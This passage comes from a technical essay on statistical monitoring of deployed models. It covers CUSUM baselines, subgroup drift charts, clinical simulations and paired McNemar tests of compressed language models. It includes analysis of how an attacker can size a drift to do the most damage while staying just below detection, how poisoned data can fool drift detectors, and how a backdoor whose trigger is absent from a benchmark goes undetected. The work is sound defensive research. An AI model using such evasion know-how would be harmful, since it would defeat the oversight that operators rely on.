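Some versions also give old data less weight. Franck and colleagues found a software library with a default forgetting factor of 0.9999, though they consider it unclear how such a factor would be used. If it weights the mean, each case counts 0.9999 times as much as the one after it, and the baseline mostly reflects the last 10,000 or so cases, or ten days in the example. The baseline then trails a steady rise by ten days, and the gap never exceeds about 0.1 points. The usual allowance is half the shift the chart is meant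 to detect, here 0.45 points. Because the gap is smaller, the total keeps drifting downward however long the rise lasts.

### Why operators move the baseline anyway

A fixed baseline is useful only while it describes what the operator should expect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary reasons why clinical data change after deployment, including new equipment, revised protocols and seasonal flu. Some of these changes make the model worse, and others only make the cases harder.

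Suppose harder cases permanently raise the error rate from 10% to 10.9% and the operator decides this is acceptable. A CUSUM with the old baseline will raise an alarm about every nine days. Staff will soon ignore the alarms and miss a real failure on top of the harmless change. In this one case, resetting the baseline is the sensible response.

Model updates also give operators a reason to reset the baseline, since last year's error rate was measured on a different model. But an operator who resets it after every update can miss a gradual rise in errors. Suppose a company updates its model monthly, and each update raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 10%. If the company compares the months before and after an update, using 30,000 labeled cases from each, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so each update passes. After nine updates, the error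 rate is 10.9%.

One compromise is to keep a fixed reference alongside the rolling one. The rolling comparison can catch large, abrupt failures without continuing to raise alerts about last year's change in traffic. The fixed comparison measures the total change since launch, and the operator resets it only after someone has explained that change.

Dolin and colleagues propose a scheme that suits the fixed-reference half of this arrangement. They compare data from after deployment with data from before it, testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance prevents alarms about trivial losses, but its effect depends on the reference. With a tolerance of 0.5 points and a fixed reference, the ramp in the example exceeds the tolerance after day 50, although the operator needs more data to confirm this.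 With a reference that is always 14 days old, the ramp never exceeds it. The tolerance also allows a complete failure on just over half a percent of the traffic, so it should not be the only protection for a small group.

If each chart gives one false alarm a year, running both comparisons can give two. To hold the total at one, the operator has to set each chart to one false alarm every two years, which lengthens the CUSUM delay for a sudden 1% change from nine days to about 11. The larger burden is probably staff time, because the fixed chart will keep flagging real but harmless changes and someone has to investigate each one. The operator can control for harder cases by rerunning the original model on a sample of current cases, but then has to pay for a second set of outputs and grades. That comparison also misses a decline that affects both models equally, such as one caused by a new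 medical guideline.

If a model attaches a probability to each prediction, the baseline can adjust to the difficulty of the cases without following the model's decline. Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM chart that checks calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. It generalizes a chart from 2000 that monitored surgical results and adjusted for how ill each patient was. When cases become harder and the model's probabilities reflect this, the expected number of errors rises and the chart does not signal. It accumulates evidence of miscalibration if the model becomes overconfident.

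However, the probabilities have to be accurate at the start. The paper's image classifier, which separated vehicles from animals, was badly overconfident on 10,000 test images until the researchers corrected its scores. The chart would also miss a model whose accuracy drops if its confidence falls to match.

### Drift that an attacker causes

An attacker who knows how the operator sets alarms can choose how large a change to make. Ramtin and colleagues modeled the damage as the detection delay multiplied by a function of the information per case. For a family of such functions, they proved that damage grows fastest when γ × D, the information in one false-alarm interval, stays near a constant. The operator would detect a larger change too soon for it to do as much damage, while a smaller change would do too little harm.

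The running example follows this pattern. If damage is the number of extra errors among the labeled cases before the alarm, a sudden complete failure causes about 20 when it affects 10% of traffic, 80 at 1%, 130 at 0.1%, and 30 at 0.01%. Damage is greatest at 0.1%, where γ × D is 1.6. A careful attacker would therefore aim for a change that monitoring the average can barely detect.

Earlier researchers studied hostile changes under the name adversarial concept drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, considered classifiers that separate legitimate from malicious cases, such as phishing pages. They listed three ways this drift differs from ordinary drift: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the classifier being attacked, and the attacker's aim is always to make that classifier fail.

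They simulated attacks on four datasets. In each stream of 20,000 cases, the attacker began sending occasional probes after case 1,000 to learn what the classifier accepted, and launched the full attack at case 10,000. The probes hardly changed accuracy, but the full attack did, and an EWMA chart of accuracy detected it on all four datasets. A second monitor, which needed no labels, counted the cases the classifier was uncertain about. It detected none of the attacks, because the simulated attacker had discarded the cases likely to look uncertain.

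Sethi and Kantardzic's own method splits the input features between two models. One makes the predictions and the other stays hidden, so an attacker cannot learn its behavior by probing. When the models disagree more often, the operator labels some cases and checks accuracy. The method detected all four attacks while using labels for at most 5% of the stream.

The success of the accuracy chart is little evidence that it would detect narrow changes. Half of each stream was malicious and the attack replaced all of that half, whereas the affected share in the running example is 1%. The chart also received every label immediately. The authors warn that when attacks are a small minority, the legitimate cases can hide their effect. For tests with 5% or 10% malicious cases, they confirmed drift with the F-measure instead of accuracy. The F-measure combines the share of malicious cases the classifier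 finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

Korycki and Krawczyk studied a different attack, on classifiers that keep learning from incoming data. The attacker inserts false data to make the system adapt to a false drift or fail to adapt to a real one. Scattered corrupted cases mainly slow the adaptation. A coherent set of false cases can also set off the drift alarm, and the system then retrains on the attacker's data.

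They tested five standard detectors and a new one on 12 streams of at least a million cases each. In some tests they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of cases, and in others they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial cases. As the attacks grew, the accuracy of classifiers that relied on the standard detectors often fell toward that of random guessing. The new detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal cases and gives less weight to extreme ones, preserved much more of the classifier's accuracy. These accuracy results are more reliable than the paper's summary score. By the score's formula, a more robust detector should score lower, but the tables present higher scores as better.

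Neither study shows that a detector can tell hostile drift from ordinary drift. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, the legitimate cases never drifted, so the detector had no harmless change to confuse with an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk used streams with real or simulated drift, but they measured the classifier's later accuracy and did not count how many alarms came from each cause. They also assume that ordinary drift becomes more common over time while attacks remain a small, perhaps periodic, part of the data. Under that assumption, a change that an attacker slowly expands over 90 days would look like ordinary drift, and a new disease that appears in a few patients could look like an attack.

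## Simulation studies: drift in subgroups and in clinical models

In a simulation, researchers decide which cases change and when, so they know whether each alarm is correct. Sethi and Kantardzic knew this for their simulated attacks, but they changed half of the traffic at once. Simulations that vary the affected share can test the theory's main prediction, that an average quickly becomes less useful for detecting change as that share shrinks. Simulated patients can also show what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions, which the formulas ignore.

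### Drift in one subgroup of loan applicants

In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) generated streams of artificial loan applications in which a single subgroup drifts. Each applicant has nine attributes, such as age, salary and education, and a fixed rule uses them to determine whether the lender should approve the loan. A program picks a subgroup at random by combining ranges of attributes. One subgroup contained applicants aged 29 to 77 who lived in a single zip code and had one of the three lowest education levels, about 5% of the total. A second rule gradually replaces the first for the chosen subgroup only, so a model trained on the first rule starts to give wrong answers.

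In each run, the researchers trained a decision tree on 10,000 applications and then gave it 200 batches of 1,000. The share of the subgroup's cases that followed the new rule rose along an S-shaped curve, from 12% in batch 50 to 50% in batch 100 and 88% in batch 150.

Four detectors, introduced between 2004 and 2016, monitored the model's errors. DDM flags a significant rise in the error rate, and EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors. HDDM compares recent data with older data using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance. FHDDM applies the same inequality to short windows. The researchers tuned each detector's settings on the benchmark itself, which favored the detectors.

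For each subgroup size, from 1% to 100% of applicants, they ran 100 simulations, half with drift and half without. All four detectors were nearly perfect once the subgroup made up about 10% of the data. None performed satisfactorily on smaller subgroups, mainly because they missed real drifts. DDM improved soonest as the subgroup grew, and EDDM lagged behind. In one example with a 2% subgroup, accuracy within the subgroup fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

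### How much evidence the streams contained

The detectors may have missed these drifts because they used the error record badly, or because the record contained too little information. CUSUM theory can help distinguish between these explanations.

If a model that normally fails on 10% of cases, as in the running example, ends up failing on every case in a 2% subgroup, its overall error rate rises to 11.8%. If the operator accepts a false alarm in about one drift-free stream in 20, γ is four million cases. An ideal CUSUM would then need about 4,600 cases, or fewer than five of the 200 batches, to detect the change if the whole subgroup changed at once.

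The benchmark's gradual drift takes longer to detect but still produces plenty of evidence. A batch adds about 0.45 units of evidence when half of the subgroup's cases follow the new rule, and 1.8 units when all do. The total is about 9 units by batch 100 and 137 by the end. A chart tuned to this drift, with the strict threshold of ln γ, or 15.2, would alarm at about batch 112. The benchmark model's ordinary error rate may have been higher than 10%, which would hide more of the change, but even at 30% the final total would be about 35 units.

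The total evidence in a stream is proportional to ρ², so very small subgroups provide too little. It falls to 15.2 units for a subgroup of about 0.7% if the ordinary error rate is 10%, and for one of about 1.3% if the rate is 30%. So for most subgroup sizes between 1% and 10%, the four detectors missed drifts that a chart with a known baseline and the right tuning could have found in the same record of right and wrong answers. Some other drifts may have been missed because the researchers chose the two rules at random, and there is little drift to find if both rules give a subgroup mostly the same answers.

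Two features of the detectors probably explain part of the loss. HDDM takes its older data from the same stream, so a drift spread over 100 batches affects both the older and the newer data being compared, much as it does with a rolling baseline. Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for any error rate, so it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25 per case. At an error rate of 10% the actual variance is 0.09, so allowing for 0.25 means the test needs nearly three times as many cases to reach the same confidence.

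### A separate chart for each group

Better charts of the average would help with a 2% subgroup, but for much smaller ones, charting each group separately helps far more. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the traffic in the running example, or one case a day, and the model starts to fail on every case. On a chart of that group alone, each error adds ln 10, or 2.3 units. The threshold is ln γ, or 12.8, so six errors in a row set off the alarm. This takes six days, compared with 143 days for a chart of all traffic.

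Detection takes six affected cases in a group of any size. Those cases take longer to accumulate in smaller groups, so the delay in days grows as 1/ρ. On the chart of all traffic, the delay grows roughly as 1/ρ² until it approaches the false-alarm interval.

| Affected share ρ | Chart of all traffic | Chart of the affected group, no overlapping groups | Chart of the affected group, each case in 1,000 groups |
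|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a quarter of a day | 0.06 days | 0.09 days |
| 1% | 9 days | 0.6 days | 0.9 days |
| 0.1% | 143 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 0.01% | 325 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The operator does not know in advance which group will fail, so it must chart all of them, and any chart can give a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 clinics each contribute one case a day, and each case updates only its own clinic's chart, for a total of 1,000 updates a day. If the model hasn't changed, a run of six errors at the same clinic occurs about once in 1.1 million updates, or once in three years across all the clinics. A run of five occurs about every 111 days. Setting the alarm at six errors in a row therefore keeps false alarms across all the charts below one a year.

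Overlapping groups give more chances of a false alarm. A patient may belong to a clinic, an age band and a language group, and to every combination of these. If each case belongs to m groups, it updates m charts, and the threshold has to rise to

h = ln(γm)

With m = 1,000, h is 19.7 and the alarm needs nine errors in a row instead of six. A case with ten recorded attributes belongs to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, counting every combination of its attributes. With 20 attributes, m is about a million, but the alarm needs only 12 errors in a row. The number of errors needed rises slowly because each additional error makes a chance run ten times less likely.

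*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a tool that monitors overlapping groups in this way. During training, it lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least a chosen minimum share of the data. After deployment, it compares the latest window of labeled cases with a reference window for each combination, and reports drift if any combination has changed by more than a set threshold. In an example based on census data, a model's accuracy drops markedly for women under 36 who work in the private sector, about 10% of the population, while overall accuracy barely changes. The minimum share screens out groups with too few cases to judge, but a minimum of 1% would also screen out the 0.1% group in the running example.

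### What a group chart requires

Someone has to define the right group beforehand. Suppose the operator defines it ten times too broadly, so that it covers 1% of the traffic and the change affects only a tenth of its cases. The group's error rate then rises from 10% to 19%, and the alarm takes about 23 days instead of six. The operator cannot chart the inputs that carry a backdoor trigger if nobody has thought to define them as a group.

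The group's cases also need labels. If the operator labels only one case in ten, chosen at random, the six days become 60.

The calculation assumes that the group fails completely. If its error rate rises from 10% to 50%, each case adds about half a unit, and a chart tuned to that rise takes roughly 25 days to give an alarm. That is still much faster than a chart of all traffic, which would take about 227 days and would give a false alarm every 365 days on an unchanged model.

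Baselines are harder to estimate for small groups. A clinic with one case a day has 30 cases in a month and about three errors, so its estimated error rate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Using the overall rate of 10% for every clinic avoids this problem but causes false alarms at clinics that treat harder cases. If 100 of the 1,000 clinics treat such cases and normally have an error rate of 30%, runs of six errors at those clinics will cause about 19 false alarms a year.

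### Searching for the group that got worse

When nobody knows which groups to define, a program can search for them. Dolin and colleagues propose a version of their before-and-after comparison in which each record contains the patient's features and whether the model was right. If accuracy falls for older patients and rises for younger ones, the average may stay the same, but the relation between age and correctness changes, and a test on the full records can detect that. They describe finding the affected group as an open problem, and their paper contains no experiments.

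*Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents and tests a search method called SHIFT. The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance worth finding. SHIFT splits the data in two. It uses one part to predict how much the model's error has risen for each kind of case, and selects the cases where the predicted rise exceeds the user's threshold. It uses the other part to test whether performance fell for those cases. The test needs fresh data because a search through enough subgroups will find one that looks worse by chance.

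One simulation drew 8,000 cases from each of two periods and changed the relation between features and outcomes only for cases with extreme values of one feature. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, while two general-purpose tests for changes in data detected it in 26% and 6%. When the inputs were shifted instead, SHIFT's detection rate was 94%. Searching for an affected group is less reliable than charting a known one, since SHIFT missed 44% of the changes in outcomes even with 16,000 labeled cases.

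The researchers also applied SHIFT to real records, using a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with low incomes, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. SHIFT found a subgroup, making up 41.8% of the patients at the new hospital, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. It also identified the number of emergency department visits as a likely cause, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this discrepancy, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. Monitoring average accuracy would also have revealed the decline, so SHIFT was useful mainly for locating its cause.

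### CUSUM charts in simulated clinics

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a model on a dataset of 217,672 mammograms and checked whether it performed worse for some groups of patients. Its sensitivity, the share of positive images it flags, was lower for patients aged 80 or over. It was also lower for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, although the dataset contained too few of them to establish the difference.

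To test a CUSUM chart of sensitivity, the researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 images. After batch 100, they raised the share of either the Pacific Islander group or the older group in each batch by 30 percentage points. The chart detected the change after one batch for the Pacific Islander group, with one false alarm, and after two batches for the older group, with four false alarms.

This is weaker evidence about narrow changes than it may seem. The chart tracked sensitivity over each whole batch, and the model did not change. Only the mix of patients did, with Pacific Islander patients going from under 1% of the images to about 31%. If their share had stayed the same and the model had begun to miss their cancers, the chart would have shown very little sign of it. A positive image from this group appears only about once in three batches, and because a batch contains only about 34 positive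 images, chance alone moves its sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) monitored the difference between two patient groups instead of an average. The researchers simulated prediction models for 16 diseases, with three random patient cohorts for each, for a total of 48 runs. One group, about 30% of each cohort, had no insurance or was on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The other had commercial insurance. The charted metric was the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of sick patients the model flagged and the other in the share of healthy patients it flagged.

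Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. From window 20, the simulation progressively lowered the model's scores for sick patients in the first group, so the model missed more of them. The study tested three CUSUM thresholds, each a multiple of the metric's standard deviation during a stable period.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected, in windows | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
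|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and resulted in only three fewer detections. However, the average delay understates how much a high threshold hinders detection, because it excludes the shifts that the chart never detected.

Errors also differed widely between cohorts, which the totals don't show. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from runs with one random cohort, while seven of the eight missed shifts came from runs with another. The second cohort had the noisiest metric during the stable period, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, although its shifts were already the hardest to detect. Seven shifts went undetected at every threshold. An operator who tunes a chart at one hospital may therefore get different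 error rates at another. With only three cohorts, it is hard to say how often this would happen.

Roy and colleagues also show how small groups limit what a test can confirm. In their synthetic data, the gap between racial groups averaged 0.27, larger than the gap of 0.19 between patients with and without secure access to food. Yet their tests confirmed the racial gap in only 11 of the 16 diseases and the food gap in all 16. The smallest racial group contained about nine sick patients, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. To estimate the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect, they used

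smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of sick patients in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.3. Nine patients give a smallest detectable gap of about 0.6. For age groups it was 0.33, three times the actual gap of 0.11, and the test found no significant age gap in any disease. They recommend publishing this limit alongside each result, so that readers can tell a small gap from a small sample.

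### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

In real hospitals, doctors act on a model's predictions, which often changes the patient outcomes later used to judge those predictions. Researchers call this performativity, and these simulations do not include it.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to the hospital within 30 days, and 60 of them would return without extra care. If every flagged patient gets a follow-up appointment and this prevents half of the returns, only 30 come back. The model now appears to be right about 30% of the flagged patients instead of 60%, even though it has not changed. If doctors come to trust the model and book more appointments over the year, its measured accuracy will decline slowly. If only one clinic starts booking them, better care can cause a decline that appears only in that clinic's results.

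*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six CUSUM procedures for a readmission model of this kind. Each procedure pairs one of three performance standards with one of two data sources.

The first standard requires the model's positive and negative predictions to be right often enough on average. The second requires the same within each predefined subgroup. The third requires that predicted risks not be overconfident for any subgroup. For example, a predicted risk of 90% violates it if the true risk is 70%.

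The data come either from ordinary care, where doctors choose who gets a follow-up appointment, or from a trial that assigns appointments partly at random. For the first two standards, the procedures correct for performativity by reweighting patients. Flagged patients who got no appointment count for more, because they are rare and show what happens without one. In ordinary care, the researchers first need a study of how doctors assign appointments, and they must assume they have recorded everything that influences the decision. The third standard needs no reweighting, because it checks the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received.

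The researchers introduced a sudden rise in readmission risk after 500 patients. They varied its size, which treatment it affected, and whether it affected all patients, a known subgroup containing 40% of patients, or a subgroup containing 35% that did not match the one on the chart. They set each procedure to have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over 4,000 patients.

A seventh, naive procedure ignored performativity. It was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but only because the accuracy it measured had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

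Of the corrected procedures, those that checked for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. Alarms under this standard are also the hardest to interpret, because they may mean that the model was overconfident in some small subgroup from the start. Which of the other two standards did better depended on how many patients the change affected and whether those patients matched a predefined subgroup. This fits the earlier calculation for a group drawn too wide.

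Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, because the trial had more of them than ordinary care did, but slowed it when the change affected patients without appointments, who were more common in ordinary care.

### How often real changes occur

Researchers who simulate drift know where they added it, so they can measure how often a method misses a change or gives a false alarm. An operator with live traffic can rarely do this, because a missed change may never be discovered. But a simulation cannot show how often narrow changes happen in practice, because the researchers decide how often to add them. Giobergia and colleagues added drift to half of their streams, and Roy and colleagues added a shift to every run.

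How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often real changes happen. Suppose a set of charts catches every real change and gives one false alarm a year. If a narrow change happens once a year, half of the alarms are real, but if one happens only once in ten years, just 1 in 11 is. Staff may then have stopped investigating alarms by the time the real one comes.

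## Repeated tests on a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark avoids the changing mix of cases in live traffic, and the operator can compare old and new answers question by question. This paired comparison can detect a smaller drop in accuracy than comparing two separate averages can, but only if the drop affects questions in the benchmark.

### Counting the answers that flipped

Questions that both versions of the model get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to each score, so only the remaining questions can change the difference between the two averages.

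*When LLMs get significantly worse* presents a test based on this fact, for operators who compress a model or change the software that runs it. In one experiment, the researchers switched an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's KV cache, its working memory of the text so far, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. They ran both versions on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| | Original right | Original wrong |
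|---|---|---|
| 8-bit version right | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| 8-bit version wrong | 1,241 | 13,512 |

Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%. The test excludes the 22,999 questions on which the versions had the same score and uses only the 2,283 flips, where the scores differed. If the change had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that at least 1,241 of the 2,283 flips would then be for the worse, which is about 1 in 59,000.

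Quinn McNemar published the original version of this test in 1947. The version here is one-sided, because it tests only for declines, and exact, because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. It therefore works even with very few flips. If nine of ten flips are for the worse, the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 1%. If eight of ten are, it is 5.5%, just above the usual 5% limit.

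If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.44 percentage points, and the drop is 1.8 standard errors. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, which makes the same drop 4.2 standard errors.

### How many questions a small drop requires

Let f be the share of questions whose score flips, N the number of questions, and δ the true drop in accuracy, which equals the rise in the error rate. The probability that the test detects the drop, called its power, is approximately

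power = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/f))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and t is the significance threshold, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. More flips make a given drop harder to detect because flips that cancel out add noise.

Suppose that f is 10% and the true drop is 0.3 points. In the running example, a complete failure on a third of 1% of the questions would cause a drop of that size. For 80% power, δ√(N/f) has to reach 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so

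N = 0.10 × (2.487/0.003)² ≈ 69,000 questions

Yet *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports a significant drop of 0.29 points with only 20,282 questions, for a larger Llama model with an 8-bit cache. So few questions were enough partly because only 4.2% of the scores flipped, 453 for the worse and 395 for the better. The other reason is that it takes fewer questions for an observed drop to be significant than to reliably detect a true drop of the same size. At f = 10%, an observed drop of 0.3 points is significant with about 30,000 questions. But if the true drop is 0.3 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, so the power is only 50%. If the larger Llama model's true drop equaled the observed one, a repeat with new questions would detect it about 64% of the time.

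Many compression studies use far fewer questions. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, calculate that a two-sided test on 500 questions with 10% flips has 80% power only for changes of about 4 points or more. In their pilot of four models on four benchmarks, the largest change was 3.2 points. They hadn't kept the individual answers, so they couldn't run a paired test afterward.

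The next table applies the power calculation to the running example, where the model's error rate on the affected share rises from 10% to 100%. It assumes the benchmark contains affected questions in the same proportion as the traffic. "Other flips" are flips unrelated to the failure, half in each direction.

| Affected share ρ | Questions for 80% power, no other flips | With 2% other flips | With 10% other flips |
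|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 2,200 | 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 7,500 | 160,000 | 770,000 |
| 0.01% | 75,000 | 15 million | 76 million |

If there are no unrelated flips, five losses and no gains are enough for significance, and the number of questions needed grows as 1/ρ. Unrelated flips raise that growth to roughly 1/ρ², the same as for an average of live traffic. Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty but not the noise from these flips.

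A nonsignificant result does not show that two versions are equivalent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the difference is smaller than that margin in both directions. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, compression typically flips 14% of scores, and Singh calculates that a two-point margin then requires 2,164 questions. However, the formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, so two equally accurate models would pass both only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,000 questions. Among 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, about 71% had too few questions either to detect a difference or to establish equivalence within two points.

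### Which changes the paired test flagged

The experiments in *When LLMs get significantly worse* included four changes that in theory should have no effect: running the same model again, using different serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and using older hardware. Still, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped. The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers slightly affects the result, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Nearly equal numbers of scores flipped in each direction, and the tests flagged none of the four changes.

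The researchers also tested 13 compressed versions of four models. With six benchmarks, they had to decide how to combine the results, and they proposed three methods:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks, as in the table of counts above. It works best when a decline affects every benchmark.
- The max-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark, where b counts the losses and c the gains. It takes the largest value and compares it with the largest values from simulated coin tosses. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
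- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values, and in simulations its power fell between the other two.

At least one method gave a p-value below 5% for eight of the 13 versions, including all three that stored model weights as 4-bit numbers. The accuracy of one of those three fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the serving software, so the test can also catch engineering mistakes.

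An 8-bit version of the smaller Llama model shows why the choice of method matters for narrow changes. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that made up about 5% of the total, it lost 17 correct answers and gained four. The max-drop p-value was 0.014. This could be a real decline on one kind of question or a false alarm. An operator who acts when any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05 may have a false-alarm rate of up to 15% per version, and the researchers tested six versions of this model. Testing every update adds further false alarms, as daily testing does.

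### Should operators drop questions that never flip?

Questions on which both versions get the same score cost money to run but do not affect the test, so *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change between versions. To find them, the researchers ran the original model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The score was the same all ten times on 5,604 questions.

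They then checked how many real flips would remain without those questions. The 4-bit version kept 2,116 of 2,472 flips, and the 8-bit cache kept 1,662 of 1,864. Dropping nearly half of the questions therefore removed 14% and 11% of the flips, respectively. If the lost flips were typical, the test's signal-to-noise ratio would fall by less than 8%, which is acceptable when the aim is to detect the general effects of compression.

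Discarding the stable questions makes narrow changes harder to detect. Compression tends to flip questions on which the model was already undecided, but a planted behavior or a faulty update can affect questions that the model always got right. Suppose an update causes as many ordinary flips as the 8-bit cache did, half in each direction, and also makes the model fail 50 questions it had always answered correctly. The reduced benchmark contains none of the 50, so it cannot detect the failure. The full benchmark contains them, but 50 extra losses among 1,864 ordinary flips give a p-value of about 0.13. The 5,604 discarded questions have only 202 ordinary flips, so testing them alone gives a p-value of about 0.0008. An operator looking for narrow changes should therefore keep the stable questions and test them separately.

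The advice may also work less well on other benchmarks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within model families and tested whether the old model's confidence in its right answers predicted which ones would become wrong. They measured how often the old model was less confident on a question that flipped than on one that stayed right, where 50% is chance. The figure was 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, 55% to 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 44% to 64% on one programming benchmark. The study tested confidence, not ten repeated runs, but its results suggest that a screen that works on MMLU-Pro may not work on harder tasks with longer answers.

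### The dispute over accuracy and flips

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) argues that accuracy hides how much compression changes a model. In its main comparison of six compression schemes on seven tasks, accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Gains and losses nearly balance even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to its first and second choices. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In a 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 13.2% of wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes,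 it has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Together, these effects make the two kinds of flip roughly equal in number.

They also present evidence that the changes matter to users. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But two compressed versions of a smaller model beat their original by about 0.3 points, which the authors attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise could account for part of the declines. They acknowledge that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visibly worse results.

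In reply, *When LLMs get significantly worse* argues that the statistics were too crude. Calling any accuracy difference under two points negligible is arbitrary when a paired test can detect a drop of 0.3 points. Flips also occur when nothing important has changed, so a flip rate of 5% has no clear meaning. One 8-bit version of the smaller Llama model flipped 8.7% of scores without losing accuracy, while the version with the 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and clearly got worse.

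The reply is convincing on whether a model has become less accurate on average, but it doesn't settle whether the model has changed in ways that matter to some users. The version that flipped 8.7% of scores changed several times as many answers as a simple rerun did. McNemar's test treats a lost answer and a gained answer as canceling out, even if they concern different people. In the earlier example, where an update fails on 1% of cases and improves slightly on the rest, losses equal gains, so the paired test detects no change. In the most extreme of Singh's comparisons with identical accuracy, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 1 on the two-sided McNemar test.

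Later studies separate real changes from noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and changes in software or batch. Another approach is to ask each question many times and, as in *Beyond the Mean* (2026), treat the answers as repeated measurements.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) applied this approach to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. When they shuffled the model labels at random, this procedure found essentially no changes. With the real labels, all nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for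 example, the average score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse.

These losses are too consistent to be rerun noise, which supports Dutta and colleagues, but they may still be minor. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader allowed small differences in format. An operator therefore has to read the questions whose results flipped, or test groups of them separately, to learn whether the losses share a subject and how serious they are.

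### When no question contains the trigger

All of these methods need at least some affected questions in the benchmark. If no question contains the trigger and the backdoor leaves all other answers unchanged, δ is zero, and the power formula becomes

power = 1 − Φ(t) = 5%

If no question in the benchmark contains the trigger, the test raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the backdoor exists, no matter how many questions there are. Comparing individual answers between tests also fails, because the only flips are ordinary ones that occur with or without the backdoor.

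### What zero failures can establish

An operator may also test for one specific failure, such as recommending a dangerous dose, and find no cases. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r ≈ 3/n

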